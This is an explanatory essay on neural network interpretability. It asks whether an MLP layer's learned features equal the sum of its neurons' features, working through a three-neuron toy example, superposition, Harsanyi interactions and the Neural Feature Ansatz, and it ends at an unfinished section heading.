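# Do a layer's learned features equal the sum of its neurons' features?

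## What the claim says and how it can be read

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network makes few errors. During training, the neurons come to respond to features of the input, such as edges in a picture or animal names in a text.

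The claim is that what a layer has learned is the sum of what its neurons have learned. No published source appears to put it in exactly these words, but an undated slide on a University of Toronto website, *The weights learned by the 100 hidden units*, comes close. It shows the weights of 100 neurons, each connected to all the pixels of an image. Most of the neurons have learned local patterns, and adding some of these patterns together rebuilds any image of the digit 2 very accurately. In this example, the features are patterns of weights, and summing them means adding them as images. Under some meanings of "feature" and "sum", the claim is true by algebra, but under others it can easily be false.

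### A layer with three neurons

In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, the neurons are in multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. Each word or word fragment has a vector, called the residual stream, that passes through the network, and every block reads from it and adds its output to it. An MLP block uses one set of weights to turn this vector into one number per neuron, then applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. It uses a second set of weights to turn the resulting activations back into a vector the same size as the residual stream.

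In a small example, the stream has two coordinates and the block has three neurons. The neurons' input weights are w₁ = (1, 1), w₂ = (1, −2) and w₃ = (−2, 1), and the nonlinearity is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Earlier layers write (1, 0) into the stream at an animal word, (0, 1) at a number, (−1, −1) at a French word and (0, 0) at any other word. At an animal word, neurons 1 and 2 both compute 1, while neuron 3 computes −2, which the ReLU replaces with 0. These three results form the layer's activation vector, (1, 1, 0).

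Each neuron also has an output vector, here v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (1, 1). The block multiplies each output vector by its neuron's activation and adds the results. At an animal word, the sum is 1·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) + 0·(1, 1) = (1, 1). This is the MLP output, and adding it to the stream changes the stream from (1, 0) to (2, 1).

| Word | Stream before the block | Activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) | MLP output |
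|---|---|---|---|
| animal word | (1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| number | (0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| French word | (−1, −1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| any other | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The activations and the MLP output are both lists of numbers, but only the activations belong to neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "neuron" for the coordinates of a privileged basis, meaning coordinates that the architecture itself singles out. The ReLU does this by acting on each coordinate separately. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but if we rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, apply the ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) again, so the result depends on the choice of axes. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special standing, because one could rotate the stream, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a network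 that computes the same thing. According to Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, earlier comparisons of neurons with other units used the coordinates of the MLP output when they should have used the activations.

### What "feature" and "sum" can mean

"Feature" most often means a property of the input, such as "this word names an animal". This is hard to define precisely, and Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first counts every function of the input as a feature, but that includes mixtures like "cat plus car", which seem to be two features combined. The second counts only properties that people understand, but that excludes, for instance, a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model might have found before any chemist. They tentatively adopt the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently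 large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

The answer depends on how "feature" is defined. If any function of the input counts, neuron 1 in the small layer cleanly represents the feature "animal word or number", and every neuron necessarily has a feature of its own. If features are instead whatever large enough networks dedicate neurons to, then a large enough network has a neuron for every feature by definition, and the only remaining question is whether the networks people actually build are large enough.

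A feature can also be a direction in activation space. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses the word this way and defines a direction as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. In the small layer, an animal word produces activations along the direction (1, 1, 0), and the combination (h₁ + h₂ − h₃)/2 equals 1 for an animal word and 0 for the other three kinds. A single neuron is the special case in which the direction runs along one axis, like (1, 0, 0).

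In work on training, "feature" often refers to the learned weights. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) summarises what a layer has learned in the neural feature matrix WᵀW, where the rows of W are the neurons' input weights. For the small layer, this is a two-by-two matrix with 6 on the diagonal and −3 off it. The paper's Neural Feature Ansatz is the hypothesis that WᵀW is proportional to a measure of how strongly each direction of the layer's input affects the network's output. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) offers an alternative derived from first principles. Whichever is right, WᵀW is a sum over neurons, because each neuron contributes the outer product of its weight vector with itself. This doesn't show whether a neuron would have learned the same weights without the others.

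"Sum" is just as ambiguous. It can mean adding vectors, as the block does with v₁, v₂ and v₃. It can also mean pooling lists, with an item on two lists counted once, or adding amounts of information in bits.

A sum over neurons is easy to confuse with a sum over features. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes the idea that a network's representation of a combined concept is close to the sum of the representations of its parts. For example, the vector for an elephant plus the vector for a pink ball gives roughly the vector for both together. This does not hold for the activations in the small layer. For *cheval*, the French for horse, suppose the stream holds the animal vector plus the French vector, (0, −1). The activations are then (0, 2, 0), but the animal and French patterns add up to (1, 2, 1). The MLP output is still exactly the sum of the neurons' contributions, 2·v₂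 = (0, 2). So a layer can be additive over neurons without being additive over features, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Four readings

On the output reading, the claim is that the MLP's output vector y equals h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ for every input, and likewise for any number of neurons, apart from a constant bias that some networks add. This is true of a standard MLP block because the second set of weights computes this sum. It could be false only in an architecture that mixed the neurons' contributions nonlinearly before they reached the stream.

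The inventory reading says that F(layer), the set of features the layer represents, is the union of the sets F(i) that each neuron i represents. Testing this requires a rule for when something represents a feature. One strict rule is that its activations must separate inputs with the feature from inputs without it. The layer separates anything that a single neuron separates, so the union can't include a feature the layer lacks. But it can miss one the layer has, and a single missing feature refutes the reading. In the small layer, the union misses three features: animal words, numerals and French words. Neuron 1 gives the same output for animal words and numerals, neuron 2 for animal words and French words, and neuron 3 for numerals and French words. Each neuron is silent for the remaining kind, but it is also silent for ordinary words, so it doesn't separate that kind either. The layer as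 a whole separates all four kinds of word, so the inventory reading is false of it, even though the output reading is exactly true.

A defender could get the correct pooled list by relaxing the rule to say that a neuron represents whatever makes it fire. Neuron 1 would then have "animal" and "number" on its list, and neuron 2 would have "animal" and "French". But so weak a rule hardly describes what a neuron does. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two requirements for part of a model to represent a concept: the part must be active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or manipulating it must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. Neuron 1 meets the first condition for animal words. But setting it to zero lowers the animal combination only from 1 to ½, while also raising the corresponding combination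 for French words from 0 to ½ and impairing the network's handling of numbers. This affects the animal feature, but not in the way that removing a part responsible for it would.

The learning reading says that each neuron i ends up with the same weights when the whole layer trains, wᵢ(joint), as when it trains by itself, wᵢ(alone), on the same data and from the same starting point. Testing this requires training again, because finished weights like those of the small layer don't show what each neuron would have learned alone. If neurons 1 and 2 end up with different weights when neuron 3 is missing, the reading is false. We can expect this to happen because training corrects the error of the network's output, to which all the neurons contribute. If two neurons already produce the right output for animal words, no error remains on those words for a third to learn from.

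The last reading is the information reading, which uses mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Under this reading, the claim is that I(h₁, h₂, h₃; Z) = I(h₁; Z) + I(h₂; Z) + I(h₃; Z), where Z is whatever one wants to know about the input. Any gap between the two sides refutes the claim for that Z, and either side can be larger. Suppose the four kinds of word are equally likely. Each neuron fires at two of the four, so it carries 1 bit about the kind of word. That makes 3 bits in total, but identifying the kind of word takes only 2, so the neurons' information overlaps. If neuron 3 is removed and Z is whether a word belongs to the pair "number or French", the gap goes the other way. Neuron 1 fires at one kind of word in that pair and one outside it, so it carries no information about Z on its own, and the same is true of neuron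 2. Together they carry 1 bit, which settles the question, because a word belongs to the pair exactly when only one of them fires.

In real networks, too, an exact sum need not resemble its terms. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) compares the next word that each neuron's output vector most favours with the one that the MLP output as a whole most favours. In every layer of a 16-layer language model, the MLP output's top word differed from every neuron's top word in at least about 68% of the examples. This is possible because a word that ranks second for many neurons can rank first in their sum.

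### Polysemantic neurons, distributed codes and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features and monosemantic if it responds to only one. All three neurons in the small layer are polysemantic. Olah and colleagues give a real example from InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which one neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether the neuron was responding to some subtle visual trait that cats and cars share, and found that it responds instead to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs, and to shiny car fronts.

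In a distributed code, several neurons carry a feature through their joint activity. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, uses "focused neuron" for a neuron that learns a single concept and "group neurons" for neurons that represent a concept in combination. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) assigns each feature a code whose bits specify which neurons become active for it. In the small layer, for example, the code for animal words is 110 and the code for numbers is 101.

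Superposition is the more specific idea that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The small layer has three features and three neurons, so its distributed code does not use superposition. Adding a fourth property with the activation pattern (1, 1, 1) introduces superposition. The animal combination then equals ½ whenever the fourth property is present, a false signal that Elhage and colleagues call interference. A later neuron can filter it out with a threshold as long as few features are active at once.

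*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation about neurons, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. People often treat the two as the same thing. The small layer supports the distinction, since its neurons are polysemantic even though it had enough of them to give each feature its own.

### Neurons or directions as the unit

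The view closest to the claim treats each MLP neuron in a language model as a key paired with a value. The key is the neuron's input weights, which determine what pattern in the text activates it, and the value is its output vector. Geva and colleagues proposed this view and had annotators examine the text fragments that most strongly activated each of 160 sampled neurons. The annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron and an average of 3.6 per neuron. This is consistent with keys that detect patterns, but harder to reconcile with each neuron representing a single feature.

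Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) turned from keys to values in a follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They split each MLP output into one "sub-update" per neuron and examined which words each one made more likely. The sub-updates often promoted a nameable group of words, such as food and drink or relative pronouns, and were easier to interpret than the whole MLP output. This is a good reason to start with individual neurons, but it does not show that a list of their features includes all of the layer's features.

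The same formula can be read another way. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, contrast this "per-neuron view" with a "per-layer" interpretation, in which the whole activation vector is the key and the second weight matrix maps it to a value. The number of keys is then unlimited, and no neuron has its own value. Both interpretations share the output reading but differ in which unit they describe.

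Those who take features to be directions deny that the inventory reading holds in general, some more firmly than others. Freiesleben names *Zoom In* as perhaps the strongest statement of the view that single neurons store concepts, even though the essay defines features as combinations of neurons. *Zoom In* also says that individual neurons are often the most helpful thing to talk about, and that the typical neuron seemed understandable after thousands of hours of inspection. It therefore treats the inventory reading as a decent approximation for image models, with awkward exceptions. Two years later, *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Chris Olah also co-wrote, described clean neurons as seemingly rare in large language models. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) also departs from the inventory reading, placing features in complex patterns of many neurons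 that fire together.

If features are directions, researchers usually find them by training extra networks. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Because only a few directions can be active at a time, each may represent a single feature. A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input, using many more units than the block has neurons, with most of them inactive on any given input. Both methods assume that neurons are poor units of analysis, which is again in dispute. Arora and colleagues argue that this belief came partly from unfair comparisons, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) is subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise".

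### What depends on the answer

If the inventory reading held, describing every neuron would describe the layer, which would be tedious but feasible. The annotators in the study of sub-updates needed 8.5 minutes per neuron on average. The smaller version of GPT-2 that they worked on has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so at that pace one person could label all 36,864 in roughly 5,200 hours, or two and a half working years. There would then be little reason to train dictionaries as well. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which applies SAEs to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, notes that if its features had matched single neurons, fitting an SAE would not have been particularly useful, because inspecting the neurons would have turned up the same features.

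If the reading fails, every entry in the catalogue of neurons can be correct, yet the catalogue can still leave out what the layer represents. "Fires at animal words and at numbers" is a true description of neuron 1. Someone with all three descriptions could work out that the first two neurons firing without the third means an animal. But a layer of 3,072 neurons has 2 to the power of 3,072 on-off patterns, and the descriptions do not indicate which of them matter. Connections also become harder to trace because, as Olah and colleagues point out, a link between two neurons with five meanings each is in effect 25 links that nobody can consider separately.

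Using learned dictionaries instead of neurons also has drawbacks. Arora and colleagues note that the dictionaries only approximate the original network and leave an error term that nobody can interpret, that their features can also be polysemantic, and that using them to follow a model through training takes extra computation. Neurons are already part of the network and reproduce its output exactly.

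## The layer's output as an exact sum over neurons

Of the four readings, only the output reading can be settled by algebra alone. In an ordinary MLP block, neuron i computes its activation from the block's input x as hᵢ = f(wᵢ·x + cᵢ). Here wᵢ is the neuron's vector of input weights, cᵢ is a constant known as a bias, and f is the nonlinearity. The second set of weights is a matrix V with one column per neuron, and the block's output is Vh + b, where h is the list of activations and b is another bias. Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers means scaling each column by its number and adding the results. Column i is neuron i's output vector vᵢ, so

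y = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ + b.

The sum is exact for every input. Each term depends only on x and its neuron's weights, so changing one neuron does not change the other terms as long as x stays the same. The bias b is not part of any neuron's term.

Llama 3 and many other recent language models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two vectors of input weights, gᵢ and wᵢ. Its activation is the product hᵢ = f(gᵢ·x)(wᵢ·x), where the first factor, the gate, scales the second. Each neuron still produces one number and the block still applies V to the list of these numbers, so the same identity holds. But Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, point out that a gated neuron's activation can be negative. A gated neuron can therefore add its output vector on one input and subtract it on another, whereas a ReLU neuron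 can never subtract it.

### Keys and values

In the key-value account of Geva and colleagues, the key wᵢ determines when a neuron fires and the value vᵢ is what the neuron adds to the output. They compare the MLP block to an earlier design called a neural memory, which scores its input against stored keys and returns a weighted average of the matching values. The only difference is that a neural memory passes its scores through a softmax, which makes the weights positive and forces them to add up to one. If an MLP block did the same, raising one neuron's score would lower the weight of all the others. The output would still be a sum, but each term would depend on every neuron's key. Because the MLP block has no softmax, we can speak of a neuron's own contribution.

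A neuron's key and value need not concern the same thing. For each neuron, Geva and colleagues checked whether the word its value most favoured was the word that came next in the text that activated it most. In the first ten of the model's 16 layers, the two almost never matched. From the eleventh layer on, the match rate rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess. Some neurons matched much more often. One in layer 15 favours the word "part", and "part" came next in 92% of the 50 texts that activated it most. For a neuron like this, the term hᵢvᵢ amounts to a readable rule about which word follows which text. Most neurons showed no such match, perhaps because the lower layers encode words differently from the final one, so that translating their values into words would produce nonsense.

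The sum also has many terms. Each layer of this model has 4,096 neurons, and between 10% and 50% of them were active on a typical input, giving roughly 400 to 2,000 non-zero terms. In the minority of cases where the layer's top prediction matched that of at least one neuron, 60% of the words to be predicted were very common ones such as "the" or "of". Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store a few very frequent patterns whole, while the other predictions must be built from many neurons.

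### A neuron's share of a next-word score

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Ignoring normalisation for now, a word's score is the dot product of the final residual stream with that word's vector u. The final stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the blocks added. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) uses this to split a score into one part per block. The output identity splits an MLP block's part further, into hᵢ(vᵢ·u) for each neuron.

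Suppose the three-neuron layer from the previous section is the last block of its model, and the word "fur" has the vector u = (1, 2). After an animal word, the final stream is (2, 1), so "fur" scores 2·1 + 1·2 = 4. The stream before the block contributes 1 of this. Neuron 1 adds (1, 0)·(1, 2) = 1, neuron 2 adds (0, 1)·(1, 2) = 2, and neuron 3 is inactive.

Real models normalise the stream before computing scores, which complicates the split. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the stream by the square root of the average of its squared coordinates. For (2, 1) the divisor is √2.5, or about 1.58, and the score of "fur" becomes 2.53. If we hold the divisor at 1.58, the shares are 0.63 for the earlier stream, 0.63 for neuron 1 and 1.26 for neuron 2, which add up to the score apart from rounding. But the divisor itself depends on every neuron's output. If we delete neuron 1, the stream becomes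 (1, 1), the divisor falls to 1, and the score of "fur" rises to 3, even though neuron 1's share was positive. The shares split the model's actual score exactly, but they don't predict what the score would have been without a given neuron.

Researchers handle this in different ways. Arora and colleagues freeze the divisor at its value for the given input when they estimate how much each neuron matters, then check the result on the unmodified model. Hakimi and colleagues leave out the final normalisation and treat the result as an intermediate score.

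Even with the scale fixed, a neuron's output vector contributes to the score of every word at once, so its contribution can't be listed as a single feature. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, 1,024 numbers determine a neuron's contributions to the scores of about 270,000 words and word fragments, so nobody can set those contributions independently. Hakimi and colleagues faced this constraint when they edited output vectors to stop models from reciting memorised text. They looked for the edit that came closest to changing only one word's score. Such an edit generally achieves only a fraction of the requested change and also alters the scores of other words.

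### Joint effects of input variables add up too

There is a second exact result, and it comes closer to being about features. A function of several inputs may respond to a combination in a way that its responses to the separate inputs don't explain. The Harsanyi interaction, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced into game theory in 1963, measures this. To compute it, one masks some of the input variables by setting them to a baseline value such as zero. Let G(T) be the change in the function's output, relative to everything being masked, when only the variables in the set T are present. The interaction of a set S is then

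I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) G(T), with the sum running over all subsets T of S.

For a single variable, this is G. For two variables, it is I({1, 2}) = G({1, 2}) − G({1}) − G({2}), the effect of having both beyond the sum of their separate effects. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes each interaction as an AND relationship, because masking any variable in S removes the interaction. The paper also shows that the interactions add up to the network's output on every masked version of the input.

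The French word *cheval* gives the small layer two variables, "animal", which adds (1, 0) to the stream, and "French", which adds (−1, −1). When both are masked, every activation is zero. The first coordinate of the MLP output is h₁ + h₃, because v₁ and v₃ have a 1 in that position and v₂ has a 0.

| Variables present | Stream | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | First output coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
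| French | (−1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| interaction of the two | | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The bottom row is the third row minus the first two. Computed directly from the output, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, which equals the sum of the interactions of neurons 1 and 3. The two must match because the measure only adds and subtracts a function's values on a fixed list of masked inputs. If the function is a weighted sum of neurons, computing the measure for each weighted neuron and adding the results gives the same total.

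Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, prove this for a network whose output is a weighted sum of its units. Their proof uses only linearity, so it applies to any MLP block. They also build each unit to be active only when all the variables in its set are present, which gives each unit exactly one interaction. An ordinary neuron with k non-zero input weights can produce up to 2ᵏ interactions, as *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* notes.

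*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) also observes that inputs can interact only where their paths meet at a shared neuron, since the final weighted sum creates no interactions. So if the MLP output has an interaction, at least one neuron must have it. If we define features as interactions, half of the inventory reading therefore holds. The neurons' combined list includes every interaction in the output, though it may also include interactions that cancel in the sum.

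Under that definition, however, a neuron can pick out a combination and still have zero interaction. Neuron 2 is the only neuron in the table that picks out *cheval*, with an activation of 2 that no other kind of word produces. Its interaction is zero because an interaction measures how far a response departs from addition, and neuron 2 represents the combination by addition. The whole interaction comes from neurons 1 and 3, which are inactive at *cheval*. The result also does not extend beyond the block's output to scores after normalisation, because each masked input has its own divisor and there is no single scale to hold fixed.

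### The same sum in other bases

The output identity appears to single out neurons as the natural parts of a layer, but it doesn't. Take any invertible matrix R with as many rows as there are neurons. Leaving out the bias,

y = Vh = (VR⁻¹)(Rh).

The right-hand side is again a sum of numbers times vectors, but the numbers are now the entries of Rh, each a mixture of activations, and the vectors are the columns of VR⁻¹. In the small layer, we could replace h₁ and h₂ with their sum p = h₁ + h₂ and their difference q = h₁ − h₂. The output is then p·(½, ½) + q·(½, −½) + h₃·(1, 1). At an animal word p is 2 and q is 0, which gives (1, 1) as before. This formula is as exact as the original, and it gives no reason to consider p and q less genuine parts of the layer than h₁ and h₂. The result about interactions doesn't distinguish them either, since it also holds for p and q.

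A similar freedom to change coordinates is why the residual stream's coordinates have no special standing. If the same were true of an MLP's activations, it would make little sense to ask what a single neuron represents.

### What the nonlinearity adds

It isn't true of activations, because of the nonlinearity. We can write p as h₁ + h₂, but no single neuron in this kind of layer could compute it, because p bends along two lines as a function of the stream and a ReLU neuron bends along only one.

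Rebuilding a layer around new neurons requires a matrix A before the nonlinearity f and a matrix B after it such that f(Az) = Bf(z) for every z. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which matrices A allow this. Any invertible matrix does if there is no nonlinearity, but with a ReLU, A can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. For example, one can double neuron 1's input weights and halve its output vector without changing what the layer computes, but one can't rotate neurons 1 and 2 into each other. This restriction is precisely what gives an MLP's activations a privileged basis, and it is a much better argument for studying neurons than the fact that the layer's output is an exact sum over them.

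Godfrey and colleagues also tested whether trained networks use this basis. They took image classifiers and counted how many coordinates of a layer matched a predefined visual concept, before and after rotating the coordinates by random amounts. In a standard ResNet-50, rotation reduced the count. When they trained a version without the ReLU at the end of each block, rotation no longer made a difference, and in ConvNeXt, another network without a nonlinearity at that point, it increased the count. This is good evidence that the nonlinearity aligns features with the coordinate axes. It is weaker evidence that the neuron is the right unit, because the test compared neurons only with random mixtures of neurons, and carefully chosen mixtures might match more concepts.

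A second experiment from the same work suggests that the alignment is only partial. Godfrey and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers from different random starting points and joined the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. The combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals when the joining step could apply any linear map plus a constant. Accuracy dropped more when the step could only reorder and rescale neurons, though still by less than 10% at all but one layer. Reordering and rescaling would have been enough if both networks had learned the same features and represented each with its own neuron. Some of what a neuron represents in one network therefore seems to correspond to a mixture of neurons in the other.

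Other work also treats the basis as an influence with no guaranteed result. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) finds that the choice of basis matters to a network, but that no single basis is necessary for reaching the same accuracy. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) measures whether activations cluster around particular directions after training. It confirms that the form of the nonlinearity determines which directions are special, though activations may gather along those directions or avoid them. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis is the likely reason they needed far fewer activations than MLP output coordinates to account for a model's behaviour. The question of whether features line up with neurons arises only when the basis is privileged. Elhage and colleagues note that such a basis encourages features to line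 up, but that they often don't.

### Thresholds and cancellation

The sum over neurons gives the exact vector that the block writes, but the neurons' effects on later layers need not add, because those layers apply their own nonlinearities. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(s − 1), where s is what it reads from the stream, and two neurons in the present layer each add 0.6 to s when active. If only one of them is active, s is 0.6 and the later neuron outputs 0. If both are active, s is 1.2 and it outputs 0.2. In the terms of the previous subsections, the two neurons have an interaction of 0.2, which comes from the later neuron's threshold, since their contributions to s add exactly.

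If the later neuron detects a feature, that feature depends on two neurons, neither of which can trigger it alone. Testing them one at a time by watching the later neuron would suggest that both are irrelevant. The opposite mistake is also possible. If one neuron adds 1.6 to s and another subtracts 0.6, the later neuron outputs 0.6 when only the first is active, and 0 when only the second is active or both are. The second neuron therefore appears to have no effect unless the first is also active.

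Picking the highest-scoring next word also works like a threshold, since a change in scores has no visible effect unless it changes which word scores highest. Hakimi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that continued the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* from memory. They set a neuron they had linked to the memorised text to zero, which removed its whole contribution from the sum, but the continuation did not change.

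Contributions can also cancel before they reach any later layer. If the small layer had a fourth neuron with the same input weights as neuron 1 and the output vector (−1, 0), the two neurons would fire at the same words, and their contributions would add up to zero on every input. A neuron-by-neuron catalogue would list "animal or number" twice, but the MLP output would be the same without both neurons.

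It is harder to establish how much of this cancellation happens in trained models. Geva and colleagues looked at cases where an MLP block changed the model's top-ranked word. The new top word was rarely the one that the block's own output ranked first. More often it was a third word, which ranked first in neither the stream nor the block's output. They conjecture that the block sometimes acts as a veto, pushing the top word down so that another can replace it. In 66 of 100 such cases examined in the last layer, the new word was unrelated in meaning to the old one. However, this cancellation is between a block and the stream, and they did not trace it to individual neurons.

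Ren and colleagues' counts are also consistent with cancellation between neurons. They chose ten words from each of a set of sentences, which gives 1,024 possible subsets, and measured the interactions in the output of three language models. On average, only about 29 to 51 interactions per sentence were non-negligible. The neurons inside those models may have had many more interactions that cancelled before the output, but the study did not measure them.

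### Why the inventory reading does not follow

The output reading is true by construction. It holds exactly whether an MLP block is trained or has random weights, so it can't be evidence about what a layer has learned, let alone about whether the layer's features are those of its neurons.

Each of the three neurons in the small layer responds to two kinds of word. If we replace them with three neurons that have input weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the first fires only at animal words, the second only at numbers and the third only at French words. With output vectors (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), the new layer writes the same vector as the old one for animal words, numbers, French words and ordinary words, though not for a mixture such as *cheval*. Both layers are exact sums over their neurons, but the inventory reading is true only of the new one.

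## Whether neurons learn their features separately

An MLP block's output is an exact sum over its neurons whatever the weights are, so this fact can't show whether the neurons learned their features separately. Learning separately would mean that each neuron would have reached the same weights if it had trained by itself. The neural feature matrix WᵀW, which summarises what a layer has learned, is also a sum over neurons, but it can't show this either because it describes weights that trained together.

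### A measure that adds up over neurons

With wᵢ for neuron i's input weights, the matrix is

WᵀW = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + … + wₙwₙᵀ.

Each term is a table with one entry for every pair of inputs. Each entry is the neuron's weight on the first input times its weight on the second.

A large entry on the diagonal means the layer gives that input a lot of weight. This can be informative, as *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* shows with a network that detects lipstick in photographs of faces. The diagonal of the network's first-layer matrix highlighted the eyes. When the researchers replaced the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips, accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points from 90.8%. Replacing the eyes in the same way lowered it by 27.2 points, to a little above chance.

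The matrix doesn't show how features are divided among the neurons. If Q is any rotation that mixes the neurons' weights, then (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW, so the mixed layer has the same matrix as the original. For example, the small layer's neurons, with input weights (1, 1), (1, −2) and (−2, 1), can be rotated into three with weights of about (1.22, 1.22), (2.12, −2.12) and (0, 0). At a French word, where the stream is (−1, −1), the first of these computes a negative number and the other two compute zero, so all three are silent, just as they are at an ordinary word. The rotated layer therefore doesn't separate French words from ordinary ones as the original does, although the two layers have identical neural feature matrices.

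### The Neural Feature Ansatz

The Neural Feature Ansatz states that this matrix, WᵀW, is proportional to the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. The AGOP is calculated from the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's input, which measures how much the output would change if each input coordinate moved slightly. Each training example's gradient is multiplied by its own transpose, and the results are averaged over all examples. If the Ansatz holds, training gives the most weight to the input directions that most affect the output.

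To test the Ansatz, the researchers trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on 121 classification tasks with tabular data. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85, and the correlation was consistently higher than that between the trained matrix and the initial one. They started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights from the final ones before computing WᵀW, so the result concerns the change in the weights during training. A correlation of 0.85 is well short of proportionality. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) still relies on the Ansatz but describes it as a high correlation.

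The two sides of the Ansatz treat neurons differently. Take a network with one hidden layer and a single output,

ŷ = v₁f(w₁·x) + … + vₙf(wₙ·x),

where each output weight vᵢ is now just a number. Its gradient is the sum of vᵢf′(wᵢ·x)wᵢ over the neurons, with f′ the slope of the nonlinearity. The outer product of this sum with itself has a term for every pair of neurons, while WᵀW only pairs each neuron with itself. For the Ansatz to hold, the terms for different neurons must either average out or happen to fit the same pattern. One of the original proofs assumes Gaussian inputs and later layers with random, independent weights. With a single hidden layer, it is easy to see why this works: vᵢvⱼ averages to zero for two different neurons, and only the self-pairs remain. Training gives no such guarantee, since it adjusts the output weights together.

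Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example in which pairs of neurons matter. The target function is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with inputs spread evenly over a square centred on zero. Two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) compute it exactly, and WᵀW has 1 on the diagonal and 0 off it. Each neuron is active on half the inputs, and both are active together on a quarter, so the AGOP has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ off it. No positive power of the AGOP is proportional to WᵀW, so the Ansatz fails. Adding a third neuron with weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero makes the Ansatz hold exactly without changing the network's output.

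Tansley and colleagues also prove a positive result for networks without nonlinearities. If adjacent layers start out balanced, meaning their weight matrices satisfy a matching condition, the first layer's WᵀW equals the AGOP raised to the power 1/L throughout training, where L is the number of layers. If the layers start out unbalanced, the network approaches the same relation when trained with weight decay, which constantly pulls all weights towards zero.

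*The Features at Convergence Theorem* replaces the Ansatz with an equation that must hold wherever training with weight decay comes to rest. At such a point, the pull of weight decay on each neuron exactly balances the pull of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For neuron i, this means that λwᵢ equals minus the average of (∂ℓ/∂zᵢ)x, where λ is the strength of the decay, ℓ is the loss on one example and zᵢ = wᵢ·x. Multiplying each neuron's equation by wᵢ and adding them up gives

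WᵀW = −(1/λ) × the average of (∇ℓ)xᵀ,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input. On two standard sets of images, this matched the trained weights more closely than the Ansatz in most layers.

The paper also constructs a case in which the Ansatz fails almost completely. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, but all except about one in 100,000 training inputs are the point (1, 1, 0, 0). The AGOP is an average over the data, so it mostly reflects x₁ and x₂, whereas the trained network puts most of its weight on x₃ and x₄, whose product has the larger coefficient. The AGOP's cosine similarity with WᵀW was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the theorem's formula. Such data are unusual, and the paper acknowledges that the Ansatz usually holds. The theorem's formula, however, correlates poorly with the weights for most of training and matches them only near the end. It describes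 the neurons' weights once they stop changing, and each neuron's part of the equation contains ∂ℓ/∂zᵢ, which depends on the output of the whole network.

### The error that neurons share

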